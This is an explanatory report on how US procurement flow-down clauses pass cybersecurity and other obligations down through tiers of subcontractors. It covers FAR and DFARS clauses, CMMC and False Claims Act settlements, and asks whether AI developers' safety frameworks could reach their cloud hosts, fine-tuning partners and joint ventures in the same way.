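# Flow-down clauses that carry obligations to subcontractors, cloud partners and joint ventures

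## What is a flow-down clause, and why is one needed?

A flow-down clause is a contract term that one party must repeat, in substance, in its own contracts with the firms that do part of the work. It is needed because a contract ordinarily binds only those who sign it, and part of the work is often done by firms that haven't. US government purchasing depends on such clauses, and Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires similar ones.

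Suppose the US Defense Department signs a contract with a large manufacturer to buy military vehicles. The manufacturer hires a machine shop to cut some of the metal parts and emails it the drawings. The shop's email is stored on an outside provider's servers. Three contracts link these four organisations, and the Department has signed only one of them. The drawings are controlled unclassified information, which means they are not secret but government rules require their protection. The Department puts that requirement into its contract with the manufacturer, but that contract does not bind the shop, which did not sign it and may never have seen it. The email provider has a contract only with the shop and probably does not know that it holds drawings of military parts.

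Swiss Automation machined parts for defence manufacturers and did not adequately protect some of the drawings, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*, published in December 2025. The company settled, and no court found it liable. But the government's case depended on the security requirement applying to suppliers as well as to the manufacturers they sold to, and on Swiss Automation knowing that it did.

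### Privity and tiers

The Department's terms stop at the manufacturer because of privity of contract, the rule that, in general, a contract binds only its parties and only they can sue on it. The firm that contracts directly with the customer is the prime contractor. A subcontractor works for the prime contractor or for another subcontractor, and each step down the chain is a tier. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Protections for Subcontractors on Federal Prime Contracts* (2015) explains that the government and the subcontractor each have a contract with the prime contractor but not with each other. The machine shop therefore cannot demand its money from the Department if the manufacturer fails to pay, and the Department cannot sue the shop for breaking a promise it made only to the manufacturer.

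Copying the buyer's terms into the lower contract does not change this. Judge Taranto (2025) addressed the issue in *Wolf Creek Railroad LLC v. United States*. With the Army's approval, American Ordnance, a contractor that ran an Army ammunition plant in Milan, Tennessee, signed a 25-year agreement for Wolf Creek to operate the plant's railway. The Army later withdrew its approval because it was going to sell the plant, and ordered every tenant out by the end of 2021. Wolf Creek argued that it had a claim against the Army because its agreement incorporated the government's procurement rules on ending contracts. The appeals court disagreed, citing the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *49.108-1 Subcontractor's rights*, which denies a subcontractor any contractual rights against the government when a prime contract ends but leaves it whatever rights it may have against the firm that hired it.

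The decision sets no precedent and depended on the special limits on suing the US government, so it does not settle what happens when a buyer sues a firm further down the contract chain. Its reasoning about copied terms is still useful. A term that flows down is a promise only to the firm one step up, unless something more extends it to others.

A practitioners' guide on the legal publishing site JD Supra explains that when an official finds non-compliance by a subcontractor, the government pursues only the prime contractor, because that is the firm it has a contract with. A prime contractor that left the clause out of a subcontract must therefore bear the risk of the subcontractor's failure itself. This gives prime contractors a reason to pass clauses down even when nobody is checking, and it gives subcontractors a reason to resist, since the clauses transfer the risk to them.

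### The clause that repeats itself

A simple instruction to the prime contractor would reach only the first tier of subcontractors. Suppose the Department's contract only required the manufacturer to put the drawing-protection terms into its subcontracts. The machine shop would then have to protect the drawings, but if it sent some of the parts to a plating firm, nothing would oblige it to put the same terms into that contract.

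Drafters solve this by writing the duty to pass the clause on into the clause itself. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.244-6 Subcontracts for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025) ends with a paragraph (d), under which the contractor "shall include the terms of this clause, including this paragraph (d), in subcontracts". A subcontractor that accepts paragraph (d) must therefore include it in its own subcontracts. The Defense Department's cybersecurity clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), has the same construction.

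In 1988, for example, Congress decided that federal construction contracts must require the prime contractor to pay its subcontractors within seven days of receiving the government's money, according to the Congressional Research Service. The prime contractor must also put similar terms into its subcontracts and require its subcontractors to include them in their own subcontracts. Each firm in the chain therefore owes prompt payment to the subcontractors directly below it, and a subcontractor can claim under these terms only against the firm directly above it.

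If one firm in the chain leaves the clause out, every firm below it is free of the obligation unless something else imposes it. The firms below can do little about the omission. Discussing a later clause on faster payment to small businesses, the Congressional Research Service observed that subcontractors generally cannot hold the government agency to account when a prime contractor fails to insert it.

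### Three devices that look alike

Two other legal devices produce similar results and are easy to confuse with a flow-down clause. The difference becomes clear when something goes wrong, for example if a thief takes the drawings from the machine shop's email account.

If the manufacturer's only duty was to insert the clause in the shop's contract, it met that duty by doing so. The shop has broken its promise to the manufacturer, which can sue the shop. The Department cannot sue the shop under that contract, and whether the Department has a claim against the manufacturer depends on what else the manufacturer agreed to.

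The Department might instead have made the manufacturer answer for the conduct of other firms, whether or not those firms signed anything. The cybersecurity clause comes close to this for cloud services. A contractor that stores protected information with an outside cloud provider must "require and ensure" that the provider meets a federal security baseline, so putting the requirement in a contract is not enough if the provider fails to meet it. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (2025) describes a Massachusetts contractor that admitted doing neither for the company that hosted its email between January 2018 and September 2022. MORSECORP paid the $4.6 million, and the announcement mentions no payment by the email host. The settlement also covered failings in MORSECORP's own security, so the sum was not for the email lapse alone.

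A legislature can also bind the lower firm directly by statute, in which case privity does not matter. The government pursued Swiss Automation under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. The Act also covers a firm that causes someone else to submit a false claim, so the government could pursue a supplier over parts it had sold to other contractors. However, the security requirement itself still came through contracts, and the statute supplied only the penalty.

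The EU's AI Act goes further and puts the duties themselves in the law, so developers don't have to write them into contracts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the Act assigns obligations to participants along the AI value chain, and that a company further down the chain counts as the provider of a high-risk AI system if it substantially modifies that system. But a statute may cover only part of a supply chain. The Miller Act of 1935 lets unpaid subcontractors on federal building projects claim against a bond that the prime contractor must buy, but only if they are in the first or second tier.

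Contract law itself has one exception to privity, the third-party beneficiary, who is not a party to a contract but has a right to enforce it. According to the Congressional Research Service, US courts generally recognise one only where the contract was meant as a gift to the outsider or to discharge a duty owed to it. The exception might sometimes help a buyer at the top of a chain. Taranto remarked that Wolf Creek's promise to maintain the Army's locomotives might suggest that the Army was a beneficiary of the lower contract. But a buyer that wants such a right would be wiser to insist that the contract grant it expressly.

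### Safety frameworks and the firms around a developer

AI developers have made their own promises, and other firms do much of the work those promises cover. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing, securing and releasing its most capable AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces the practice to 2023 and finds that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced hacking ability, and models acting autonomously. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework by November 2025.

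The usual mechanism is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance. If testing shows that a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, the developer commits to adding protections before going further, such as tighter security, restrictions on who can use the model, or a halt. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR compared twelve published policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

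A framework starts out weaker than a defence contract in one respect, because it is a policy the company publishes about itself, whereas the manufacturer in the vehicle example owes its duty to a customer who signed the contract and can sue. The leading companies committed to having frameworks under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that laws including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require them. But many of the measures in the frameworks remain voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly and had done worst on securing model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

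The weights also often sit on another company's premises, because many developers rely on cloud hosts to store and run their models. Earlier in a model's life, contractors may collect and label data, write example answers or carry out parts of the training. After release, deployment partners offer the model to users inside their own products or platforms. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a healthcare app, where one organisation trains a language model and the app's developer fine-tunes it (trains it further for its own purpose). The finished product draws on at least four participants, not counting further suppliers of computing power and data.

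Joint ventures are harder to classify as outside parties, because the developer is on both sides of the arrangement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one up with Blackstone and other Wall Street firms to spread the use of Claude among businesses. Hornstein, in *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, reports that the venture, called Ode with Anthropic, made its first acquisition after launching in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*, describes a second plan, with the private equity firm Hg, for a consultancy with hubs in London and Berlin. The Federal Acquisition Regulation addresses a similar problem in its clause on commercial products, which defines "subcontract" to include transfers between a contractor's own divisions, subsidiaries and affiliates, so that a company cannot avoid the clause by keeping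 the work within its corporate group.

Some relationships fit none of these headings. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists a September 2026 arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture for independent evaluation of Anthropic's models, as part of a commitment to embed evaluators at Anthropic. An embedded evaluator may see a good deal of confidential material even though it does not build, host or sell the model, so a promise about security would have to account for evaluators too.

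A developer may also know little about what happens in the supply chain beyond its own contractual partners. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the limit of a firm's view the "accountability horizon", a term from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests three reasons why the business that finally uses a system may not know about a risk. Firms further up the chain may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several firms' components interact, and appear only once the system is in use. A contract term could deal with the secrecy by obliging each firm to pass on what it knows. It could do much less about risks that nobody in the chain has noticed, though it might oblige someone to test for them.

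A developer can therefore keep a safety promise to the letter while a partner that isn't bound by it does the work, whether or not anyone intends to escape the promise. A developer that promises to protect its weights may store them in a host's data centre, guarded by the host's security staff. It may test a model thoroughly before release, but a partner may then fine-tune the model into something the tests never covered. It may promise to watch for misuse when the records of use belong to the company whose product the model runs in. The question is whether developers could pass their safety commitments to these companies, as defence contractors pass down the duty to protect drawings, and who could enforce them.

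## How do US procurement rules make contractors pass clauses down?

US procurement rules set flow-down requirements clause by clause. Most clauses that contractors must pass down include an instruction, usually in the last paragraph, on which subcontracts must repeat them. Some clauses must go into every subcontract, while others are required only in subcontracts that exceed a certain price or involve a certain kind of information. Suppliers of ordinary commercial goods get extra protection from these requirements, because a firm that sells the same bolts to carmakers and the army may refuse army orders that come with terms no other customer asks for.

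### The list for commercial suppliers

That protection is the main purpose of clause 52.244-6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which lists the clauses that a contractor must put into subcontracts for commercial products and services (roughly, the kinds that private customers also buy). The version printed in the FAR has 24 entries, covering such things as business ethics, whistleblowers' rights, human trafficking, the employment of veterans, faster payment of small businesses and the use of US-flagged ships. Some have their own conditions, such as the ethics clause, which applies only if the subcontract exceeds a set value and runs for more than 120 days.

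Agencies have largely stopped using that version. They now use a replacement dated November 2025, written as part of a rewrite of the whole regulation. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 44 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) reproduces it with a table of 21 clauses. The printed version allowed a contractor to add "a minimal number" of further clauses if it needed them to meet its own obligations. The replacement omits that permission, and under its accompanying instructions officials may not require any clause that isn't in the table.

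The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, is stricter. Its clause 252.244-7999, set out in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 44*, forbids the contractor itself to put a government procurement clause into a commercial subcontract at any tier, unless that clause calls for its own inclusion or the FAR lists it. The contractor must repeat this prohibition in its own subcontracts.

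### Why prime contractors pass down more than they must

Outside commercial purchases no such limit applies, and prime contractors often pass down far more than the rules require. The simplest reason is that they remain responsible for the whole job, even when an official has approved a subcontract. They therefore practically need some terms that the rules don't require them to pass down. For example, if the government can cancel the vehicle contract whenever it likes, but the manufacturer can't cancel the machine shop's order on similar terms, the manufacturer may have to pay for parts that nobody wants.

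Audits also encourage contractors to pass clauses down. Under clause 252.244-7998, many defence contractors must maintain a purchasing system that meets 24 criteria. One is that all subcontracts contain every applicable flow-down clause, together with "any other clauses needed to carry out the requirements of the prime contract". A cautious purchasing department will read this open-ended wording broadly. Officials consider whether to review a contractor's system once they expect its sales to the government to exceed $50 million over the next year. If they find a serious weakness and the contractor doesn't correct it, they can disapprove the system and, where the contract provides for it, withhold payments. An auditor can spot a missing clause by reading the subcontract, and an unnecessary clause costs the prime contractor little because the supplier has to comply with it.

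Contractors are also unsure what they are supposed to protect. In *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, Kyzer (2026) describes a persistent problem over which information needs protection and who has to identify it, and says it affects how contractors price and plan their work. A manufacturer that can't tell whether a drawing is controlled can attach the security clause to every order and leave its suppliers to work out whether it applies. That is safe for the manufacturer, but a small shop may pay for security it doesn't need, or sign the order without reading the clause.

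### The defence cybersecurity clause, step by step

Clause 252.204-7012 of the DFARS, the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR, protects the drawings in the vehicle example. According to the law firm Miles & Stockbridge's guide, *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, officials must include the clause in all the Department's solicitations except those solely for off-the-shelf goods. Its presence in a contract is therefore little evidence that the contractor handles anything sensitive.

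The security duties depend on "covered defense information", which is essentially controlled unclassified information connected with the contract. Information can qualify if the Department supplies it and identifies it as protected, or if the contractor creates, receives or stores it while doing the work. A drawing by the manufacturer's own engineers can therefore be covered even if no official has seen or stamped it. This is one source of the confusion Kyzer describes.

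A contractor that holds such information on its own computers must apply NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Revision 2 contains 110 requirements, including limiting access to authorised users, asking for more than a password at login, keeping logs of activity, encrypting controlled information and controlling who can enter the building. NIST published Revision 3 in 2024, but the Department has kept its contractors on Revision 2. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) confirmed this in July 2026, while suspending the next stage of CMMC, the certification programme meant to check compliance.

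The clause also sets out what a contractor must do after a break-in. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting the information, or the system that holds it, must look for evidence of what the intruder reached and report to the Department within 72 hours of the discovery. It must also send in any malicious software it isolates, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give the Department access for forensic work if asked. Because the 72 hours run from discovery, a firm with poor monitoring may report months after the break-in without missing the deadline, though it may have broken the security requirements in the meantime.

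Outside cloud providers come under a different standard. The contractor must ensure that they meet security requirements equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. FedRAMP is the programme through which the US government vets cloud services for its own agencies, and the Moderate baseline contains more than 300 controls. A provider without a FedRAMP authorisation can still qualify as equivalent, but in a memorandum released in January 2024 the Department asked for full compliance with the baseline, assessed by an accredited outside assessor. The contractor must also ensure that the provider complies with the clause's terms on reporting incidents, preserving evidence and allowing access.

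Paragraph (m) requires the contractor to include the clause, with paragraph (m) itself, in any subcontract whose performance will involve covered defense information, or which provides transport or logistics support that the Department has designated as operationally critical. This includes commercial subcontracts. The contractor may change only the names of the parties, so it can't soften the terms for a supplier it wants to keep. It must decide whether the information the supplier needs is still protected, and consult the Department's contracting officer if necessary. Sometimes it can avoid the question by sending less information. For example, a supplier that needs only the length and thread of a bolt may not need the drawing of the vehicle.

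### One drawing through three tiers

Suppose the manufacturer sends a controlled drawing to the machine shop, the shop sends it to the plating firm, and the plating firm sends it to a laboratory that tests the coating. The shop is in the first tier, the plating firm in the second and the laboratory in the third. All three need the drawing for their work, so every subcontract in the chain must contain the clause.

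The manufacturer's two main duties to the Department are to protect the drawing on its own systems and to put the clause into the shop's subcontract. The shop owes the manufacturer the same protection and must put the clause into its contract with the plating firm, which must do the same with the laboratory. If the laboratory leaves the drawing on an open server, only the plating firm can sue it for breach of contract.

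The shop's email provider stores the drawing, although it doesn't machine or test anything. If the provider doesn't meet the FedRAMP standard, the shop has broken its promise to the manufacturer, even if the provider assured the shop in writing that it complied.

Unlike a lawsuit, a report of a break-in goes directly from the subcontractor that discovers it to the Department. The subcontractor must then give the incident number, which the Department assigns automatically, to the prime contractor or the next firm up. If hackers enter the plating firm's network, the Department should know within 72 hours of the discovery, and the machine shop soon afterwards. The manufacturer may never find out, because paragraph (m) does not expressly require the shop to pass the number on. The Department gets information from firms it has no contract with, but this depends on the clause having reached them.

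Procurement officials deliberately keep the government legally separate from subcontractors. Under the Department of Energy's text, a contracting officer must not consent to a subcontract that would oblige the officer to deal directly with the subcontractor, or that would make a court judgment or settlement between the prime contractor and subcontractor binding on the government. These rules keep the government out of thousands of private disputes, but they also mean that it manages most of its suppliers through other contractors.

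### What the overhaul of 2025 and 2026 changed

The rewrite of the FAR, called the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul, began with an April 2025 executive order under which the regulation should contain only what is required by statute or needed for sound procurement. *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*, by the law firm Wiley, describes its two phases. In the first, the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, published model text for each part, and agencies generally had 30 days to adopt it through class deviations. These are instructions that let officials depart from the published regulation for a whole category of contracts. The second phase is ordinary rulemaking, with published proposals and public comment.

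The rule therefore exists in two versions, the older one still printed in the Code of Federal Regulations and the new one applied by nearly all agencies. The Defense Department followed with deviations from its own supplement, most effective from 1 February 2026. Miles & Stockbridge warns contractors to expect old and new clauses together for some time, because agencies add the new ones and remove the old ones at different speeds. A subcontractor may find the same duty under two clause numbers in its orders.

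| Subject | Earlier number | Number in use, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses that must reach commercial subcontracts | FAR 52.244-6 | FAR 52.244-6, with new text |
| Basic safeguarding of contractors' computer systems | FAR 52.204-21 | FAR 52.240-93 |
| Protecting covered defense information | DFARS 252.204-7012 | DFARS 252.204-7012 |
| The Department's own security assessments | DFARS 252.204-7020 | DFARS 252.240-7997 |
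| Defence contractors' purchasing systems | DFARS 252.244-7001 | DFARS 252.244-7998 |
| Limits on clauses in defence commercial subcontracts | DFARS 252.244-7000 | DFARS 252.244-7999 |
| Diversity programmes | none | FAR 52.222-90 |

Most of the cybersecurity changes only renumber or move existing rules. The basic safeguarding clause has a new number but keeps its 15 requirements. The defence clause keeps its number, but the instructions to officials on when to use it have moved to a different part of the supplement. The Department deleted one notice, 252.204-7019, which had required bidders to hold a current assessment against the NIST standard, and left assessments to the certification programme.

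The list for commercial subcontracts has changed more, though it has shrunk less than talk of cutting might suggest. The table that the Department of Energy reproduces omits five entries in the printed list: whistleblower rules for the 2009 stimulus programme, a ban on segregated facilities, the equal opportunity clause, a minimum wage set by executive order, and the basic safeguarding clause, which agencies still put into their own contracts under its new number. Clause 52.240-91 now combines separate prohibitions on Kaspersky software, certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, ByteDance apps, some foreign drones and products barred by supply-chain security orders. The new table also adds six clauses, including labour standards for service workers and checks on employees' right to work.

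Some of those additions come from merging two systems. The printed rule, *44.403 Contract clause*, requires 52.244-6 only in contracts that are not for commercial products or services, because commercial prime contracts had their own list elsewhere. The new text requires it in both commercial and non-commercial contracts. Contractors now have one main table to consult, which may help small firms more than the removal of a few clauses.

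On 20 April 2026 the government also issued clause 52.222-90, which contractors must pass down to subcontractors at every tier. It concerns what the government calls racially discriminatory diversity, equity and inclusion activities, defined as disparate treatment by race or ethnicity in matters such as hiring, promotion and vendor agreements. Sheppard Mullin's *FAR Overhaul Continues* (2026) explains that the clause applies to contracts and subcontracts above the micro-purchase threshold, below which agencies can buy with few formalities. Commercial suppliers must accept it too, and the only exception to passing it down is for work performed or delivered outside the United States.

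Clause 52.222-90 has unusually strong enforcement terms. A contractor must report to the contracting officer any conduct by a subcontractor that may violate the clause, if the contractor knew about it or could reasonably have known. Violations can lead to cancellation of the contract and exclusion from government work. The clause also declares compliance material to the government's decisions to pay, which would help the government in a False Claims Act case. By contrast, paragraph (m) of the cybersecurity clause does not require a manufacturer to monitor its machine shop's security or report the shop's failings. 52.222-90 is evidence that a flow-down clause can make each firm monitor the firms it hires. It also gives a prime contractor a reason to question its suppliers closely, which they may resent.

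None of this is permanent yet, and the deviations govern new contracts until final rules replace them. The FAR Council published its first proposed rules on 23 June 2026, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, another Wiley guide. They included Part 40, on information and supply-chain security, and each proposal identified the related clauses that should flow down to commercial subcontracts. The Council is also considering renumbering every clause in the regulation, so the numbers in the table above may change. Part 44, which governs subcontracting and 52.244-6, came in a second batch on 18 September. Comments closed on 19 October, and *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* counts eight of twelve planned rulemakings under way by then, with no date for final rules. At the start of December, Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026)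 still expected the last four proposals before the end of the year.

A proposed section 1.109 would make any part of the FAR that no statute requires expire after four years unless the Council renewed it. Schwabe, a law firm that advises small and Native-owned contractors, notes that an expired section would remain in the FAR until a further rulemaking removed it. Even so, every four years someone would have to defend the flow-down duties that no statute requires.

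### When somebody leaves a mandatory clause out

Clauses go missing, and more easily when their numbers are changing. What follows depends on which contract lacks the clause.

If the government leaves a mandatory clause out of its contract with the prime contractor, a court may treat the clause as present anyway. The rule comes from *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States*, which the US Court of Claims decided in 1963. The Army had cancelled a contract to build housing at Fort Polk, Louisiana, after deciding to close the post. The contract had no clause allowing the government to cancel for its convenience, and without one the builder could claim the profits it would have made on the unbuilt houses. But the procurement regulations required such a clause. The court held that the regulations had the force of law, read the clause into the contract and refused the lost profits. It upheld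 its decision on rehearing, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit later limited the doctrine in *General Engineering & Machine Works v. O'Keefe* (1993) to mandatory clauses that express a significant or deeply ingrained strand of procurement policy. The same court applied it in *K-Con v. Secretary of the Army* (2018), reading bond requirements into construction contracts that lacked them. Whether the doctrine would also cover the cybersecurity clause is open to argument. The clause is mandatory in nearly all defence contracts, which helps the government's case, but protecting unclassified data on contractors' computers is a much newer policy than the right to cancel a contract.

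If a prime contractor leaves the clause out of a subcontract, a court might not add it. In *Energy Labs v. Edwards Engineering* (2015), a federal trial court in Illinois considered an equipment order between two private companies working on a federal project. The order lacked the Buy American terms that one company wanted to enforce, and the judge declined to use the *Christian* doctrine to add them. The decision does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court, but the reasoning behind *Christian* supports it. A government official has no authority to bargain away a regulation, and a company that deals with the government is expected to know the limits of that authority. Neither point applies when a manufacturer places an order with a machine shop. The manufacturer can agree to whatever terms it likes, and the shop can reasonably assume that the order contains all of them.

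*UPMC Braddock v. Harris* (2013) reached the opposite result. Three Pittsburgh hospitals treated patients for a health plan that covered federal employees. The Labor Department said this made them subcontractors, bound by rules against employment discrimination. A federal trial court in Washington held that they were bound, even though they had never signed the equal opportunity clauses and the health plan's contract with the government defined "subcontractor" to exclude hospitals.

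The difference comes mostly from the regulations. The Labor Department's rules made the equal opportunity clause part of every covered subcontract, whether or not anyone had written it in, so the court didn't have to extend a doctrine about government contracts to private ones. Paragraph (m) requires the contractor to insert the clause but doesn't specify what happens if the contractor forgets.

The hospitals' case is also weaker authority today than it looks. In 2014 the appeals court vacated the judgment because the dispute had become moot, so the decision is now useful only as an example of one judge's reasoning. In January 2025 the president revoked Executive Order 11246, the source of the main equal opportunity clause in the case, so that clause is not in the new table. The case also involved statutes on veterans and disabled workers, which remain in force, and their clauses are still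 in the table.

If the manufacturer forgets to include the cybersecurity clause in the machine shop's order and thieves take the drawing from the shop, the Department can hold the manufacturer to its promise to insert the clause, and may find fault with its purchasing system. The shop has probably not broken any cybersecurity promise, unless the order contained a separate confidentiality term. The manufacturer can ask the shop to accept the clause for future work, but the shop may want a higher price, and the plating firm and the laboratory will also have to agree.

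## Who checks that defence subcontractors comply?

Defence subcontractors mostly check themselves. A supplier that holds controlled drawings scores its own security, enters the score in a government database and reaffirms its compliance every year. The company that hired it must pass on the right clause but doesn't have to inspect anything, and the Defense Department sends its own assessors to only some firms. The Department had planned to require independent certification much more widely from 10 November 2026, but suspended the plan in July. Employee lawsuits exposed most of the failures that have led to settlements.

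### The prime contractor's part

In the vehicle example, the manufacturer must pass the cybersecurity clause to the machine shop but doesn't have to visit the shop or test its network. A careful manufacturer may ask for evidence because it remains responsible for the whole job, but if it uses a questionnaire, it is relying on the shop's own account. The manufacturer also wants its parts on time, and an answer that reveals a problem might mean finding another supplier.

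Government reviews of a manufacturer's purchasing system don't show whether its suppliers comply. A manufacturer with perfect paperwork can pass while its suppliers leave drawings on unsecured servers. The reviews are meant for contractors with large government sales, so officials are unlikely ever to look at how a small machine shop buys from its plating firm.

### How a supplier scores itself

A company that meets all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, the security standard that the clause imposes, scores 110. The scoring method subtracts one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. A company that missed 22 five-point requirements but met the other 88 would score zero. The lowest possible score is -203.

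The company enters its score in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a government database. Under current rules, a company that handles controlled unclassified information must repeat the self-assessment every three years and affirm its compliance annually, according to the Department of War. If it misses an affirmation, the assessment lapses. It may leave some requirements unmet for up to 180 days if it has a written plan to meet them. Companies that hold only less sensitive contract information assess themselves each year against 15 basic requirements and get no grace period.

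A self-assessment has some force even if nobody checks it, because the score is a statement to the government. If someone discovers that the score was false and that the company knew, prosecutors can use it as evidence of fraud.

### When the government looks for itself

The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, part of the agency that manages defence contracts, can examine a company's systems and score them itself. Its assessment of LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, shows how far the Center's score can differ from the company's own.

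LOGZONE won Navy contracts in March 2021 and November 2022 for logistics, inventory and facilities support. In October 2021 it reported a perfect score of 110. Government assessors finished their own examination more than two years later, in February 2024, and gave it -170, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026). LOGZONE had lost 280 of the 313 points that a company can lose.

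The government alleged that LOGZONE had billed the Navy while knowing it did not meet the standard. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* says the missing protections could have led to significant theft of sensitive defence information, but does not allege that any theft occurred. The $507,144 settlement, announced in June 2026, was about three quarters of the roughly $682,000 LOGZONE had received under the contracts.

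Crowell & Moring point out that the case began with the government's assessment rather than a whistleblower. This is good evidence that such assessments can catch a badly wrong score. But LOGZONE contracted directly with the Navy, so its case can't show how often government assessors check lower-tier subcontractors.

### Certification and its suspension

The Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020 to verify compliance, which companies had until then largely self-reported. In 2019 its Inspector General had found that contractors did not consistently implement the required protections, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

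CMMC did not add many security requirements for most companies. It mainly changed who would confirm that they met the existing ones. The programme has three levels:

| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who was to assess it under the full programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, for defence-related information, an accredited outside organisation, every three years |
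| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

Companies must reach the level set for a contract before they can win it. Subcontractors must also meet a required level, which depends on the information they receive. The manufacturer could therefore, for the first time, ask the machine shop for a certificate from someone who had inspected its systems.

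The first phase relied on self-assessment and began on 10 November 2025. The second was due on 10 November 2026 and would have required contractors and subcontractors handling controlled unclassified information to pass outside assessments, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*.

It was unclear whether the programme would have enough assessors. By December 2025 its accreditation body, The Cyber AB, had authorised 92 assessment organisations, and 633 assessors were certified. The GAO estimated that the defence supply base included about 200,000 companies, though many of them hold no controlled information. Even if just 30,000 needed a certificate every three years, each organisation would have to average about 109 assessments a year.

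Government staff also needed training. The programme office wanted about 113,000 people, or 70 percent of the relevant purchasing workforce, to take an introductory course within a year of the start. By September 2025, 267 had finished it. Officials told the GAO that they could waive assessment requirements if problems arose, but the auditors replied that waivers would not create more assessors and that frequent use could defeat the programme's purpose.

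On 13 July 2026 the Department suspended the second phase and all later stages. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), left the cybersecurity clause and the self-assessments in force and kept "select government-led assessments", without saying how many. Officials may now require only self-assessments under CMMC. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) told contractors to expect officials to remove outside certification from contracts and solicitations that already required it.

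The Department gave a reform task force 60 days to review the programme. Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, said the task force included officials from the Small Business Administration and the White House but would not name its members, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). She promised to publish the task force's report.

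In September, Davies said the Department wanted a new system that would check security continuously instead of at a single moment and would cover factory-floor machines, which CMMC did not address. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) also reports that companies wanted the Department to mark controlled information consistently. That would help the machine shop, which can't protect the right drawings if nobody has told it which ones are controlled. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Neither the outline nor Davies's remarks restored outside assessment in the supply chain.

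### How a supplier can "cause" a false claim

The remaining threat is the False Claims Act, which also covers a company that causes someone else to submit a false claim. The Swiss Automation settlement shows how the Act can apply to a supplier that never billed the government. In the vehicle example, the manufacturer bills the Department for a vehicle that contains the machine shop's parts. The Department expects the drawings for those parts to have been protected at every tier. If the shop knew of the requirement and ignored it, the government can argue that the shop made the manufacturer's bill false, even if the manufacturer knew of no problem. The government can make this argument without a contract between the shop and the Department.

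The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Swiss Automation applies this theory to nine purchase orders from 2022 and 2023, although two entries in its list are identical. The company paid $421,234, of which $146,231 was restitution, and did not admit liability. Swiss Automation is a small supplier, but it paid almost 2.9 times the restitution, while LOGZONE paid exactly twice. The agreement gives no reason for the multiple.

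The government learned of the problem from Jaime Gomez, the company's former quality-control manager, who filed the suit in August 2022 and received $65,291 of the settlement, according to the Justice Department. One of the listed orders is dated October 2023, so if the allegations were right, drawings were still poorly protected 14 months after he sued. The company may not have known about the suit by then, because whistleblower suits under the Act begin under seal. The settlement did not resolve Gomez's separate claim that the company had retaliated against him.

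No court has tested the theory in this case. Swiss Automation could have argued that it did not know of the requirement, that its security had nothing to do with its customers' bills, or that the government would have paid anyway. The flow-down clause matters most to the first argument, because the company would have found it hard to deny knowing of the requirement if a customer's purchase orders had included the clause. Without it, the government would have needed other evidence that the company knew. The clause can therefore help the government prove fraud, even though it can't sue a supplier it has no contract with for breach of contract.

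### What the other cases have in common

Most of the published settlements involve companies with their own government contracts. The table below lists eight defence cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Company | Settled | Paid | Work concerned | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Army and Air Force contracts | Whistleblower |
| Raytheon, RTX and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | 29 defence contracts and subcontracts | Whistleblower |
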